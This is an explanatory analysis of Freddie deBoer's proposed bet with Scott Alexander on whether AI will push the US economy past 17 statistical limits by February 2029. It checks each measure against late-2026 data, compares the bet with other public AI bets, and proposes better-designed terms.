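| April prices multiplied as if independent | 8% | Gains $4,200 |
| Kling's 60%, with the occupational condition added as an unrelated risk | 43% | Gains about $700 |
| Reader of Kling's post | 50% | Breaks even |
| Manifold, 23 February | 61% | Loses $1,100 |
| Highest chance the April prices allow | 71% | Loses $2,100 |
| Automated account on Manifold | 85% to 90% | Loses $3,500 to $4,000 |

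Whether the bet was good or bad for Alexander could depend on the meaning of "occupational category" alone. If there was a 70% chance that some detailed occupation would halve in the official figures, deBoer had at most a 30% chance of winning, and Alexander would gain at least $2,000 on average. But the bet had no judge, so to collect, Alexander would have had to persuade deBoer that a fall in the number of prosthodontists, for example, meant the economy was no longer normal.

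These averages also treat a dollar as equally valuable whoever wins, which is doubtful for a bet about economic upheaval. A commenter on Kling's post pointed out that if Alexander owned shares and AI transformed the economy, he would probably gain much more than $5,000 on them. He would therefore tend to win the bet when he least needed the money. The commenter thought both men's reputations mattered more than the stake.

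## How do the 17 measures stand in December 2026?

Nearly ten months into the three-year period, none of deBoer's measures with recent data is close to its limit. Unemployment is lower than in February, employment in professional and business services is higher, and productivity is growing a little more slowly than in 2025.

The table gives each measure's starting point, its latest reading and what it would take to cross the limit. The February figures for conditions 2 and 10 come from *Labor Force Participation Rate* and *All Employees, Professional and Business Services*, two series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. "About" marks a round number.

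| No. | Measure | In or near February 2026 | Latest reading | What would cross the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unemployment (BLS) | 4.4% | 4.0% (November) | A rise of 14 percentage points |
| 2 | Participation, ages 25 to 54 (BLS) | 83.9% | 83.7% (September) | A fall of nearly 16 points |
| 3 | Jobs in each occupational category (BLS employer survey) | May 2025 estimates | None since February | Any category losing half its jobs |
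| 4 | Real GDP (Bureau of Economic Analysis) | First-quarter level | Growing at a 4.3% annual rate (third quarter) | Growth of about 13% a year, or a fall of nearly a third |
| 5 | Nonfarm productivity (BLS) | Up 2.7% in 2025 | Up 2.1% over the year (third quarter) | One year above 8%, or just under 8% a year until the end of 2028 |
| 6 | S&P 500 | About 6,840 | Nasdaq, as a rough guide, up about 7% since February (4 December) | Below about 2,700 or above about 22,200 |
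| 7 | CPI inflation (BLS) | The three-year average starts here | About 3.7% over 12 months (autumn) | About 25% a year for the other two years |
| 8 | Median Fortune 500 profit margin | Mostly 2025 accounts | None since February | A margin below 2% or above 35% |
| 9 | Five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 | About 30% | Moves daily with share prices | The five more than quadrupling in value relative to the rest |
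| 10 | Professional and business services jobs (BLS) | 22.41 million | 22.59 million (November) | A loss of 8 million jobs |
| 11 | Jobs in deBoer's five white-collar occupations (BLS) | About 4.7 million (May 2023) | None since February | A loss of about 2.1 million jobs |
| 12 | Median wage in computer and mathematical jobs (BLS) | About $106,000 (May 2024) | None since February | A fall to about $42,000, after inflation |
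| 13 | College wage premium (BLS) | About 65% | Quarterly series that moves slowly | Graduates' pay falling by a fifth relative to high school graduates' |
| 14 | Gini coefficient (Census Bureau) | About 0.49 | None since February | A rise of about 0.11 |
| 15 | Top 1%'s income share | About 15% to 20%, depending on the method | None since February | A share of 35% |
| 16 | Top 0.1%'s wealth share (Federal Reserve) | About 14% | Quarterly series that moves slowly | The share more than doubling |
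| 17 | Median household income relative to the mean (Census Bureau) | About 70% | None since February | A fall to about 42% |

"None since February" means that no published figure yet covers any period after the bet began. This is true of seven of the 17 conditions, including the one on occupational categories, which traders thought deBoer was most likely to fail. The monthly figures still provide some indirect evidence that several of these conditions are holding. For example, if the five white-collar occupations had lost two million jobs since February, the loss would be hard to miss in the industry totals.

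### Unemployment and participation

In February 2026, traders on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, gave a 37% chance that unemployment would exceed 5% during the year and a 4% chance that it would exceed 10%, according to *AI Employment Futures*, an online collection of forecasts and market prices. The highest rate so far this year is 4.4%, in February, with one month still to be reported. Forecasters on Metaculus expected unemployment of 6.19% for 2027, about a third of deBoer's ceiling.

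Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, but the labor market was weaker than that rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although economists had expected a gain of nearly 90,000, and the labor force shrank by 178,000. Gould wrote in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons, because workers had left the labor force. Rainey (2026) added in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the year.

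That million is probably a statistical artifact. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that BLS adopts new population estimates every January but doesn't revise the earlier months, so a correction can look like a sudden loss of workers. In an experimental BLS series that removes the break, the labor force grew by 337,000 over the year, which is still slow compared with growth of more than a million the year before.

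Low immigration also makes weak job growth poor evidence that AI is replacing people. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration was near zero. A few years ago, the same average would have been a sign of recession.

Labor force participation at ages 25 to 54 avoids part of this problem because it is a share of the population. According to FRED, it averaged 83.9% in the first quarter, 83.7% in the second and 83.5% in the third. It probably stayed near September's 83.7% after that. Berger gives the share of this age group in work as 80.7% in both October and November, and the group's October unemployment rate of 3.6% implies participation of 83.7% that month. Participation would fall to deBoer's floor of 68% only if about 20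 million people in this age group stopped working and stopped looking for work.

### Growth and share prices

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. This is fast growth for the United States, but three full years of it would total 13.5%, far below the 35% that deBoer allows. If GDP grew about 2% between the first and third quarters, it would now have to grow about 13% a year to reach that limit by the end of 2028.

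So far AI seems to have affected output more through the construction of data centers than through people's use of the software. Building a data center adds to GDP immediately, even if no office ever becomes more efficient. BLS reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and below the 2025 rate, although AI has improved a great deal since then.

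The AI build-out is also raising employment in some industries for now. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) credits it with helping manufacturing add 104,000 jobs and construction add 93,000 over the year to November.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) that the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index, lost 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record. After another drop on 4 December it closed at 24,187, still roughly 7% above its mid-February level. The S&P 500 is broader and normally swings less. It lost about half its value in the dot-com crash of 2000 to 2002, so even a repeat of that would probably leave deBoer within his 60% limit.

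The five largest companies' share of the S&P 500 isn't close to its limit either. Going from 30% to 65% would require the five to become more than four times as valuable relative to the other 495 or so. The largest companies in early 2026 were Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which together make up around half of the Nasdaq Composite. If they had risen nearly that much, the Nasdaq would be up far more than 7%.

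### White-collar work and the most exposed jobs

Professional and business services have added about 180,000 jobs since February. The first estimate for October was a gain of 70,000, and Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026) suggested the gain could reflect a change in how firms see AI. One month's figure is weak evidence for that. More than a quarter of the gain came from temporary-employment agencies, and BLS has since revised the sector's October total down by about 30,000.

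BLS doesn't publish monthly counts of software developers, writers or translators. The nearest substitute is employment in the industries where such people work, which Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives for October:

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Data processing and web hosting | 480,700 | 454,800 | −5.4% |
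| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | −4.4% |
| Advertising and public relations | 481,100 | 478,200 | −0.6% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
| Accounting and bookkeeping | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Management and technical consulting | 1,860,000 | 1,905,700 | +2.5% |
| Business support, including call centers | 643,400 | 622,100 | −3.3% |

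The first three rows cover most of the companies whose main business is software. Employment in those rows fell by 75,000, or 2%. AI may be reducing the demand for programmers, but the decline could also be because technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and have been cutting back since. Wolf Street blames both, and points out that many people who left the information sector now do similar work for employers in other industries. According to *AI Employment Futures*, forecasters at the Threshold 2030 conference expected programming jobs to fall by 9% by 2030. A decline of 2% a year would be close to that forecast and far below deBoer's 45%.

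Suleyman's forecast covered lawyers, accountants and marketing people. Their industries have hardly shrunk, and law firms have grown. These figures don't refute him, because his earliest date is February 2027 and he predicted the automation of tasks.

Writers are harder to track because many of them freelance, and the employer survey doesn't count freelancers. The declines in publishing and broadcasting are consistent with fewer staff writing jobs, but those industries also employ programmers, salespeople and camera crews. The latest official count of translators is still from May 2025, and it showed no decline. Translation agencies belong to an industry group that grew by 1.7% over the year to October, but the group also includes veterinarians and market researchers, so its growth is almost no evidence about translation.

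Signs of a decline are clearer in customer service. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call center jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

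The global decline works out to about 2% a year, so American business support services are shrinking faster, at 3.3%. The comparison is rough because the American category also includes debt collectors and document-preparation firms, and excludes the many customer service workers whom banks, insurers and shops employ directly. Some of the work may also have moved abroad, and these figures don't distinguish that from work lost to chatbots. The Straits Times reported in November that Philippine contact centers and business process firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the country's industry association.

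The monthly household survey groups occupations very broadly, but it includes the self-employed. Employment in office and administrative support fell by 2.2% between March, as reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026), and October. The largest fall among the ten groups was 6.1%, in installation, maintenance and repair, where language models can do little of the work. Sampling error and the time of year can easily produce changes of this size, so the fall in office jobs is weak evidence of an effect from AI.

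Managers and professionals, the group that should suffer first if AI is replacing office workers, are doing well. Their unemployment rate was 2.1% in October, compared with an average of 2.5% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. The information sector, which includes web hosting, publishing, film and telecommunications, had the highest unemployment rate of any industry in the October report, at 6.4%.

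### Research on AI and employment

Industry totals don't show how much of a change in hiring is due to AI. Researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing workers whose jobs AI could largely do with workers whose jobs it couldn't.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since generative AI came into wide use. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar decline. The researchers controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company's general troubles can't explain the gap. It is harder to rule out that firms stopped hiring junior programmers after the boom of 2021 and 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

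In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured exposure to AI partly by what people used Claude for at work. Using the government's household survey, they found no systematic increase in unemployment among exposed workers since late 2022. They also found that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant. The two studies are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and graduates who go back to college or take work elsewhere don't count as unemployed.

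Employers reported very little change from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had affected neither employment nor productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, which is almost the same period as the bet, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%.

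If the executives are right, deBoer has little to worry about. They know their own hiring plans, but they answered before the rapid progress of late 2026. They may also be no better than anyone else at forecasting a technology that changes every few months. Their forecast would have to be wrong by a factor of about ten for AI to come close to breaking the limit on productivity.

None of deBoer's conditions measures the youngest workers separately. About 14.7 million people aged 20 to 24 have jobs, 9% of all workers, and only some of them are in occupations exposed to AI. AI could therefore make starting a career much harder for graduates without pushing any of his measures near its limit.

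### Workers' falling share of income

Employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Gross domestic income is the economy's total pay, profits, rent, interest and taxes on production. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) that this year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

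One percentage point of gross domestic income is more than $300 billion a year, so even small changes in workers' share matter a great deal to them. The share would be expected to fall if AI let companies produce more without paying for more labor. But it had been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and a quarter of strong profits can lower it without AI. The low figure is therefore consistent with an effect of AI but isn't good evidence of one.

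DeBoer's inequality conditions would reflect such a shift only indirectly. If profits kept growing faster than pay, the gains would go mostly to people who own a lot of stock, and the top 0.1%'s share of wealth would rise. The Gini coefficient would capture less of the change, because the Census Bureau's usual measure of income excludes capital gains.

The conditions also miss smaller kinds of hardship. Average hourly pay rose by 3% over the year to November while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier. In October the number of people working part time who wanted full-time work rose by 339,000, to 4.8 million, and all of them count as employed.

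### What would have to happen by February 2029

For unemployment to pass 18% in the 26 months left, nearly 24 million more people would have to be out of work, an increase of more than 900,000 a month. Professional and business services would have to lose 8 million jobs, almost as many as the whole economy lost in the recession that began at the end of 2007.

The condition on occupational categories could fail with far fewer job losses. An occupation whose employment has held steady so far would have to shrink by about 27% a year to lose half its jobs by the settlement date. At their current rate of decline, business support services would take about 20 years to lose half their jobs. A small occupation could still do so much sooner, and no figure published so far would show whether this has begun.

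Productivity is the nearest limit among the measures of the whole economy, judging by Manifold's prices. Suppose output per hour grew by 1% between the first and third quarters of 2026, in line with its recent pace. To be 20% above its starting level in the last quarter of 2028, it would have to grow by another 18.8% in nine quarters:

1.20 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 1.188

1.188^(1/2.25) ≈ 1.0796

That is just under 8% a year, nearly four times the current rate. If the rate varied slightly from year to year, it would probably break the separate limit of 8% in any one year first.

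Output per hour could also rise by 18.8% without rapid growth in output, if total hours fell. Suppose businesses' output grows by 4.3% a year, the rate that GDP reached in the third quarter, or about 10% over the nine quarters. Total hours would then have to fall by 7.4%. With no change in the average workweek, that would mean about 10 million fewer private-sector jobs. If everyone who lost one of those jobs kept looking for work, the number of unemployed people would rise from 7 million to 17 million, an unemployment rate of about 10%. DeBoer would lose the bet with unemployment well below the 18% ceiling that his readers had thought too generous.

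## What would the result show about AI, and would other terms have tested it better?

DeBoer presented the bet as a test of AI, but none of his 17 conditions mentions AI. A war or a recession could therefore make him lose even if he is right about AI, and he could also win despite being wrong about it.

DeBoer would win with GDP up by 30%, for example, even if AI had clearly caused it. A commenter on Manifold thought people would notice growth like that without statistics, because they would see it in their neighbors' new cars and the food on their own tables.

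The commenter's strongest point was that either man could win the bet with a result that better fit the other's view. If growth came in just under deBoer's ceiling, deBoer would win even though the outcome was closer to what Alexander expects. Alexander would win if one occupation collapsed in an otherwise ordinary economy, which is closer to what deBoer expects. The commenter declined for this reason when another trader told them to put money on the question.

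### How far should the result change anyone's mind?

Suppose "occupational category" means a large group of jobs, and there is an 8% chance that something unrelated to AI breaks a condition. If AI is an ordinary technology, deBoer has a 92% chance of winning. If Alexander's June forecasts are right, there is also roughly a 4% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by February 2029. Assuming that would break a condition, deBoer's chance of winning falls to about 88%.

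The two percentages are so close that a deBoer victory would be almost no evidence for his view over Alexander's. Someone who began undecided between them should move from 50% to 51% in deBoer's favor. A loss would be slightly more informative and should move the same person to about 59% in Alexander's favor, but most losses would still come from chance rather than AI. Which condition failed would matter far more, because a shortage of prosthodontists would be no evidence of AI's effect, while a productivity boom with low unemployment would be good evidence.

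The result would test the views of people who expect an upheaval before 2029, such as Shumer's more excitable readers, much better than it would test Alexander's. If someone's view of AI gives deBoer only a 20% chance of winning, and he wins, a reader who began undecided between that view and deBoer's should end up about 82% confident in deBoer's.

Within days of the offer, Kling saw that deBoer could collect $5,000 in 2029 and be wrong by 2032 or 2034. Kling expected the economy to breach the bet's benchmarks within six or eight years, and thought that skepticism would then have been "the wrong place to stand". He cited some students in Austin who were already using OpenClaw, an AI agent that had not existed a few weeks earlier, and whom he expected to far outperform today's workforce.

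A few keen students are weak evidence for a forecast about the whole economy. The productivity part of Kling's forecast could also come true without AI, since seven years of growth at the 2025 pace would take productivity past deBoer's limit. Kling is much bolder about unemployment and the Gini coefficient.

### AI's abilities rose quickly in 2026

METR, whose measurements Alexander relied on, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, the horizon would double 7.5 times in the 27 months then left before the bet settled in February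 2029. It would reach about 4,900 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

Even specialists have had trouble forecasting AI progress. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had raised the record from about five hours to about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. November's 27 hours is close to the original guess, but METR had changed its tasks by November. The March estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

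The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary economic life. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published 13 months later, reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

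That is a sixteenfold rise, and it does not yet appear in the productivity statistics. One reason is that Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and the latest productivity figures stop at the end of September. The employer survey could also miss such a change because these projects go to freelancers.

Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review report on METR's tests of work that is harder to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for a choice of research direction.

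Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI recorded in real work and 41 times those Google recorded. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. If AI falls this far short of benchmark trends on messy work at the companies that build it, it is unlikely to do better at other companies, such as insurers.

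The AI Futures Project reached a far more dramatic conclusion in the same month. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speedup from AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

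Both findings can be true, because a laboratory can speed up by handing AI thousands of short tasks even if AI still fails at most long ones. The forecast makes deBoer's settlement date more interesting than it was in February, since a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would leave between 13 and 26 months for economic effects to appear. If the AI arrived on schedule and deBoer still won comfortably, that would be strong evidence that economic effects lag behind AI's abilities.

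### Why the economy might hardly notice

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people and organizations will set the pace of change more than AI's abilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. A tenfold increase in promising compounds might at first only lengthen the queue for trials.

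They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They want to know whether testing could be made faster too, for example by simulating part of it on computers. They criticize both people who assume superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit the technology around them.

The word "normal" causes some confusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. A normal technology in this sense can transform an economy over a few decades. DeBoer shares Narayanan and Kapoor's expectations for 2029, but he doubts that AI will transform the economy at all.

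The four possible combinations of ability and economic effect would support different people:

| By February 2029 | Economy stays within deBoer's limits | AI pushes the economy past them |
|---|---|---|
| **AI can do most office work** | Diffusion is slow, as Kapoor and colleagues argue and Alexander allowed | Alexander was right about AI's importance and too cautious about its speed |
| **AI still falls well short** | DeBoer's skepticism looks best | Partial automation was enough, which few people on either side predicted |

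DeBoer wins in both boxes of the left-hand column, so a win for him wouldn't show which box is correct. The difference between those boxes is most of what he and Alexander disagree about.

On the evidence of 2026, deBoer can fairly point out that the economy stayed well inside his limits even as AI improved at an extraordinary rate. Anyone who expected that improvement to push the economy outside those limits within months was wrong, though deBoer can't claim that the technology stalled.

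Alexander can point out that he allowed for this delay, and that AI's abilities have risen at least as fast as his June figures assumed. But because his median diffusion gap is ten years, almost no evidence before the mid-2030s could count against his economic forecast. DeBoer can fairly object to that, whatever one thinks of his three-year deadline. A forecaster who expects a long delay should name an effect that ought to be visible sooner, such as a shift in hiring or a rise in productivity within particular industries.

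### What other people have bet on

Other public bets about AI have used fewer measures and uneven stakes. The table gives the break-even probability for the person betting on dramatic change.

| Bet | What counts as dramatic change | Stakes, for change v. against | Break-even | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBoer's offer | Any of 17 conditions fails by February 2029 | $5,000 v. $5,000 | 1/2 | Never agreed |
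| Manheim v. Grilo | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | $1,000 v. $2,000 | 1/3 | Rate was 4.0% in November |
| Karnofsky v. Caplan | World output quadruples or halves by the end of 2044 | $1,000 v. $5,000 | 1/6 | 18 years left |
| Remmelt v. Marcus | AI companies' revenue crashes by the end of 2026 | $5,000 v. $25,000 | 1/6 | Marcus has all but won |

The unemployment bet is the most similar to deBoer's. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) sets out the terms, under which the loser donates to a charity of the winner's choice. The bet is on average unemployment over 12 months, so a brief shock can't easily decide the result. If unemployment stayed at 4% for the first half of 2027, it would have to average more than 12% in the second half for Manheim to win.

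The single measure doesn't isolate AI, though. Manheim said his pessimism came partly from short AI timelines and partly from US economic policy and the risk of recession. He suspected that AI companies were propping up a stalled economy and would either keep succeeding and displace workers or fail and bring down the stock market. He could therefore win whether AI succeeded or failed.

Caplan and Karnofsky dealt with uncertain statistics by trusting Caplan to judge their bet. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that inflation-adjusted world output in some year was at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Caplan has promised to count production that official figures might miss, such as factories that autonomous AIs had built in space for their own purposes. He has also named three substitute judges in case he dies. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year,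 and Karnofsky believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period.

The stakes rise with inflation but earn no interest. That slightly favors Karnofsky, who could collect soon after output crossed a threshold but wouldn't have to pay until 2045. If he expected to win in about 2035 and could earn 2% a year above inflation, his break-even probability would fall from 16.7% to about 14%.

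The crash bet is nearly over. Remmelt needed two of three things to happen: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, more than 40 times the annual threshold, so Remmelt would now need both of the others. Figures in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026) imply that Nvidia's data-center revenue was about $108 billion that quarter. It would have to fall by 92% to reach the threshold.

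Yet the bet has hardly tested Remmelt's belief. He expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly in investment, and thought customers might keep paying for their subscriptions. He had proposed measuring venture capital and company valuations, but Marcus wanted to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs could move, so they compromised on revenue. Remmelt accepted a poor measure partly because he was getting long odds. He later cut his estimate of his chance of winning from a quarter to an eighth, below his break-even point, but kept to the bet. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but this didn't affect the bet because it was based on revenue.

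Alexander had won an AI bet before deBoer challenged him. In 2022 he bet a reader $100 that within three years an image generator would follow complicated instructions about which objects went where. They agreed on five descriptions of unlikely scenes, and a program would pass if it got at least three right, with ten attempts at each. Alexander announced victory after three months, but readers disputed the pictures, some of which showed robots instead of the people he had specified. He announced it again in 2025, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, when newer programs could draw the scenes correctly.

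The image bet undermines deBoer's case for using only economic statistics. Two people can bet on what AI can do without first defining intelligence, if they agree on the tasks in advance. They may still argue about the results, as the two people in the image bet did until better pictures settled the argument. But winning such a bet is weak evidence about employment, since a program can draw a fox in lipstick without putting many illustrators out of work.

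Long bets can work too. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) mentions a bet on autonomous vehicles that he made with his friend Ryan Avent in 2010. It came due in March 2026, Lee won, and the two recorded a podcast about what they had got right and wrong. The bet ran for 16 years, six more than Alexander proposed to deBoer.

### Does refusing to bet show insincerity?

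The case for betting is strongest when the alternative is a vague prediction, which the forecaster can reinterpret forever. Manheim said he bet mostly to put his unusually pessimistic views on record, for himself as well as for others. Betting money also discourages exaggeration. Someone who publicly gives a 50% chance of mass unemployment but won't risk $100 to win $1,000 on it probably doesn't believe the number.

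A refusal proves much less when the odds are bad, as they were for Alexander. Some people also refuse because they have no firm opinion. Thomas Kwa, who commented on Grilo's post, thought 8% unemployment was unlikely in 2027 but said 2029 "could be a different story". Grilo offered him the same odds for 2029. Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on timelines or unemployment, and listed other beliefs he might bet on.

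Enthusiasm for betting can also make bets less informative. Dan Keys, another commenter, warned that people who regard betting as virtuous may accept odds at which they expect to gain nothing. He thought onlookers learn most when both sides believe they are getting a very good deal. Manheim had said his own terms were close to fair by his estimates. Onlookers could learn from this that he gave high unemployment a probability of about a third, but not that he was confident of beating Grilo.

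The size of the stake matters only relative to what the bettors can afford. When a reader asked Remmelt and Marcus why $5,000 was better than $50, one answer was that larger sums make people more serious. Another reader replied that the same sum is a much stronger signal from a student than from a rich person.

Bets about AI have a further difficulty, because the outcome may change what money is worth. Let *k* be the value to Alexander of a dollar in the world where he wins, compared with a dollar in the world where he loses. At even stakes, his break-even probability is:

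1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If a dollar is worth the same to him whether he wins or loses, *k* is 1 and he needs a 50% chance of winning. If AI has made him so rich that another dollar is worth a tenth as much, he needs 91%. If he wins because AI has killed everyone, *k* is zero and no odds are good enough. A person who sincerely expects catastrophe could therefore refuse every bet of this kind.

Money can also be worth *more* to the person who predicted trouble. Manheim called his bet a hedge, since $2,000 for charity would do more good in a bad recession. Remmelt planned to spend his winnings on organizing communities against AI companies when a crash had weakened those companies. Both men could reasonably accept slightly worse odds than their probabilities justified, so their willingness to bet makes them look a little more confident than they were.

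A bet on catastrophe can work if the optimist pays in advance. Caplan described such a bet in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017). He gave Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity, $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still around in 2030. The pessimist can spend the money before the catastrophe he predicts, while the optimist risks not being repaid.

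People sometimes propose investments as a better test than bets. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) reports that the economist Tyler Cowen had been challenging people who worry about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias answered that the advice he had received from such people was mostly optimistic about AI companies, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. An investor can expect AI to be both profitable and dangerous. But Nvidia's shares can also rise because companies are buying too many chips, so a profit on the shares is poor evidence that AI will be transformative.

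### Terms that would have tested the disagreement better

A better bet could use four measures instead of 17, with tighter limits. Each would carry a quarter of the stake, so one unusual result couldn't decide the whole bet. Readers were already judging the conditions separately. For example, the LessWrong user zeshen took deBoer's side on all of them except the one about occupational categories.

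| Measure | AI's side wins this quarter of the stake if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | It averages more than 10% over a calendar year, and judges find that AI was the main cause |
| Productivity | Output per hour grows by more than 4% a year, averaged over three calendar years |
| White-collar work | Combined employment in deBoer's five occupations falls by at least 20 percentage points more than total employment |
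| Large occupations | Any detailed occupation that began with at least a million jobs loses half of them, after subtracting the fall in total employment |

All four would be remarkable. Annual unemployment has not averaged 10% since the Depression, although it came close in 1982, and 10% is the bottom of the range that Amodei predicted. Productivity growth of 4% would be a percentage point higher than in the computer boom of the late 1990s. The minimum of a million jobs would exclude translators and prosthodontists but keep software developers and customer service representatives, whose disappearance would be significant.

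Comparing white-collar jobs with all jobs is a simple way to filter out shocks other than AI. A pandemic that closed restaurants, or a recession that hurt every industry, would lower both figures, and only the difference would count. The comparison is imperfect because a financial crash could hit office workers hardest. Three-year averages similarly smooth out temporary swings in productivity, such as the jump in 2020, when many low-paid service workers lost their jobs, and the slowdown that followed.

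Unemployment has no equally simple filter, so the bettors would need judges. They could choose three economists and some substitutes, and cancel that quarter of the stake if the three didn't agree. The economists may well disagree, but that would affect only a quarter of the money. The bettors should also decide in advance what happens if the government stops publishing a data series or changes it. Manheim raised this with Grilo only after their bet had begun, and suggested choosing an arbiter or calling the bet off.

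For employment, the bet could use the household survey's annual averages, which include freelancers and which BLS publishes early the following year. The bettors could settle the bet on the averages for 2028, 2031 and 2035, with separate stakes for each date. The 2028 date would give deBoer his early test, 2031 would test Kling's prediction, and 2035 would be close to Alexander's 2036. The limits on total change would have to be wider for the later dates.

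The two men should record AI's abilities on the same dates. They could set aside a few hundred paid freelance projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, keep them secret so that no company could train on them, and record what share the best AI completed acceptably. They need not bet on the score. If deBoer won the economic bet while AI completed 95% of the projects, that would show the economy had stayed normal even though AI could do most of this kind of work.

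The odds should come from what each side believes. DeBoer hasn't published a probability, so suppose he gives AI a 1% chance of disrupting the economy by the first date and 5% by the last. For Alexander, use the 4% and 19% that his June forecasts imply for AI doing half of knowledge work, although his estimates for these milder limits might be higher. Setting the odds halfway between the two men's probabilities, with $5,000 in total at stake on each date, gives:

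| | First date | Last date |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's probability | 4% | 19% |
| DeBoer's assumed probability | 1% | 5% |
| Halfway point | 2.5% | 12% |
| Alexander risks | $125 | $600 |
| DeBoer risks | $4,875 | $4,400 |
| Each expects to gain, by his own estimate | $75 | $350 |

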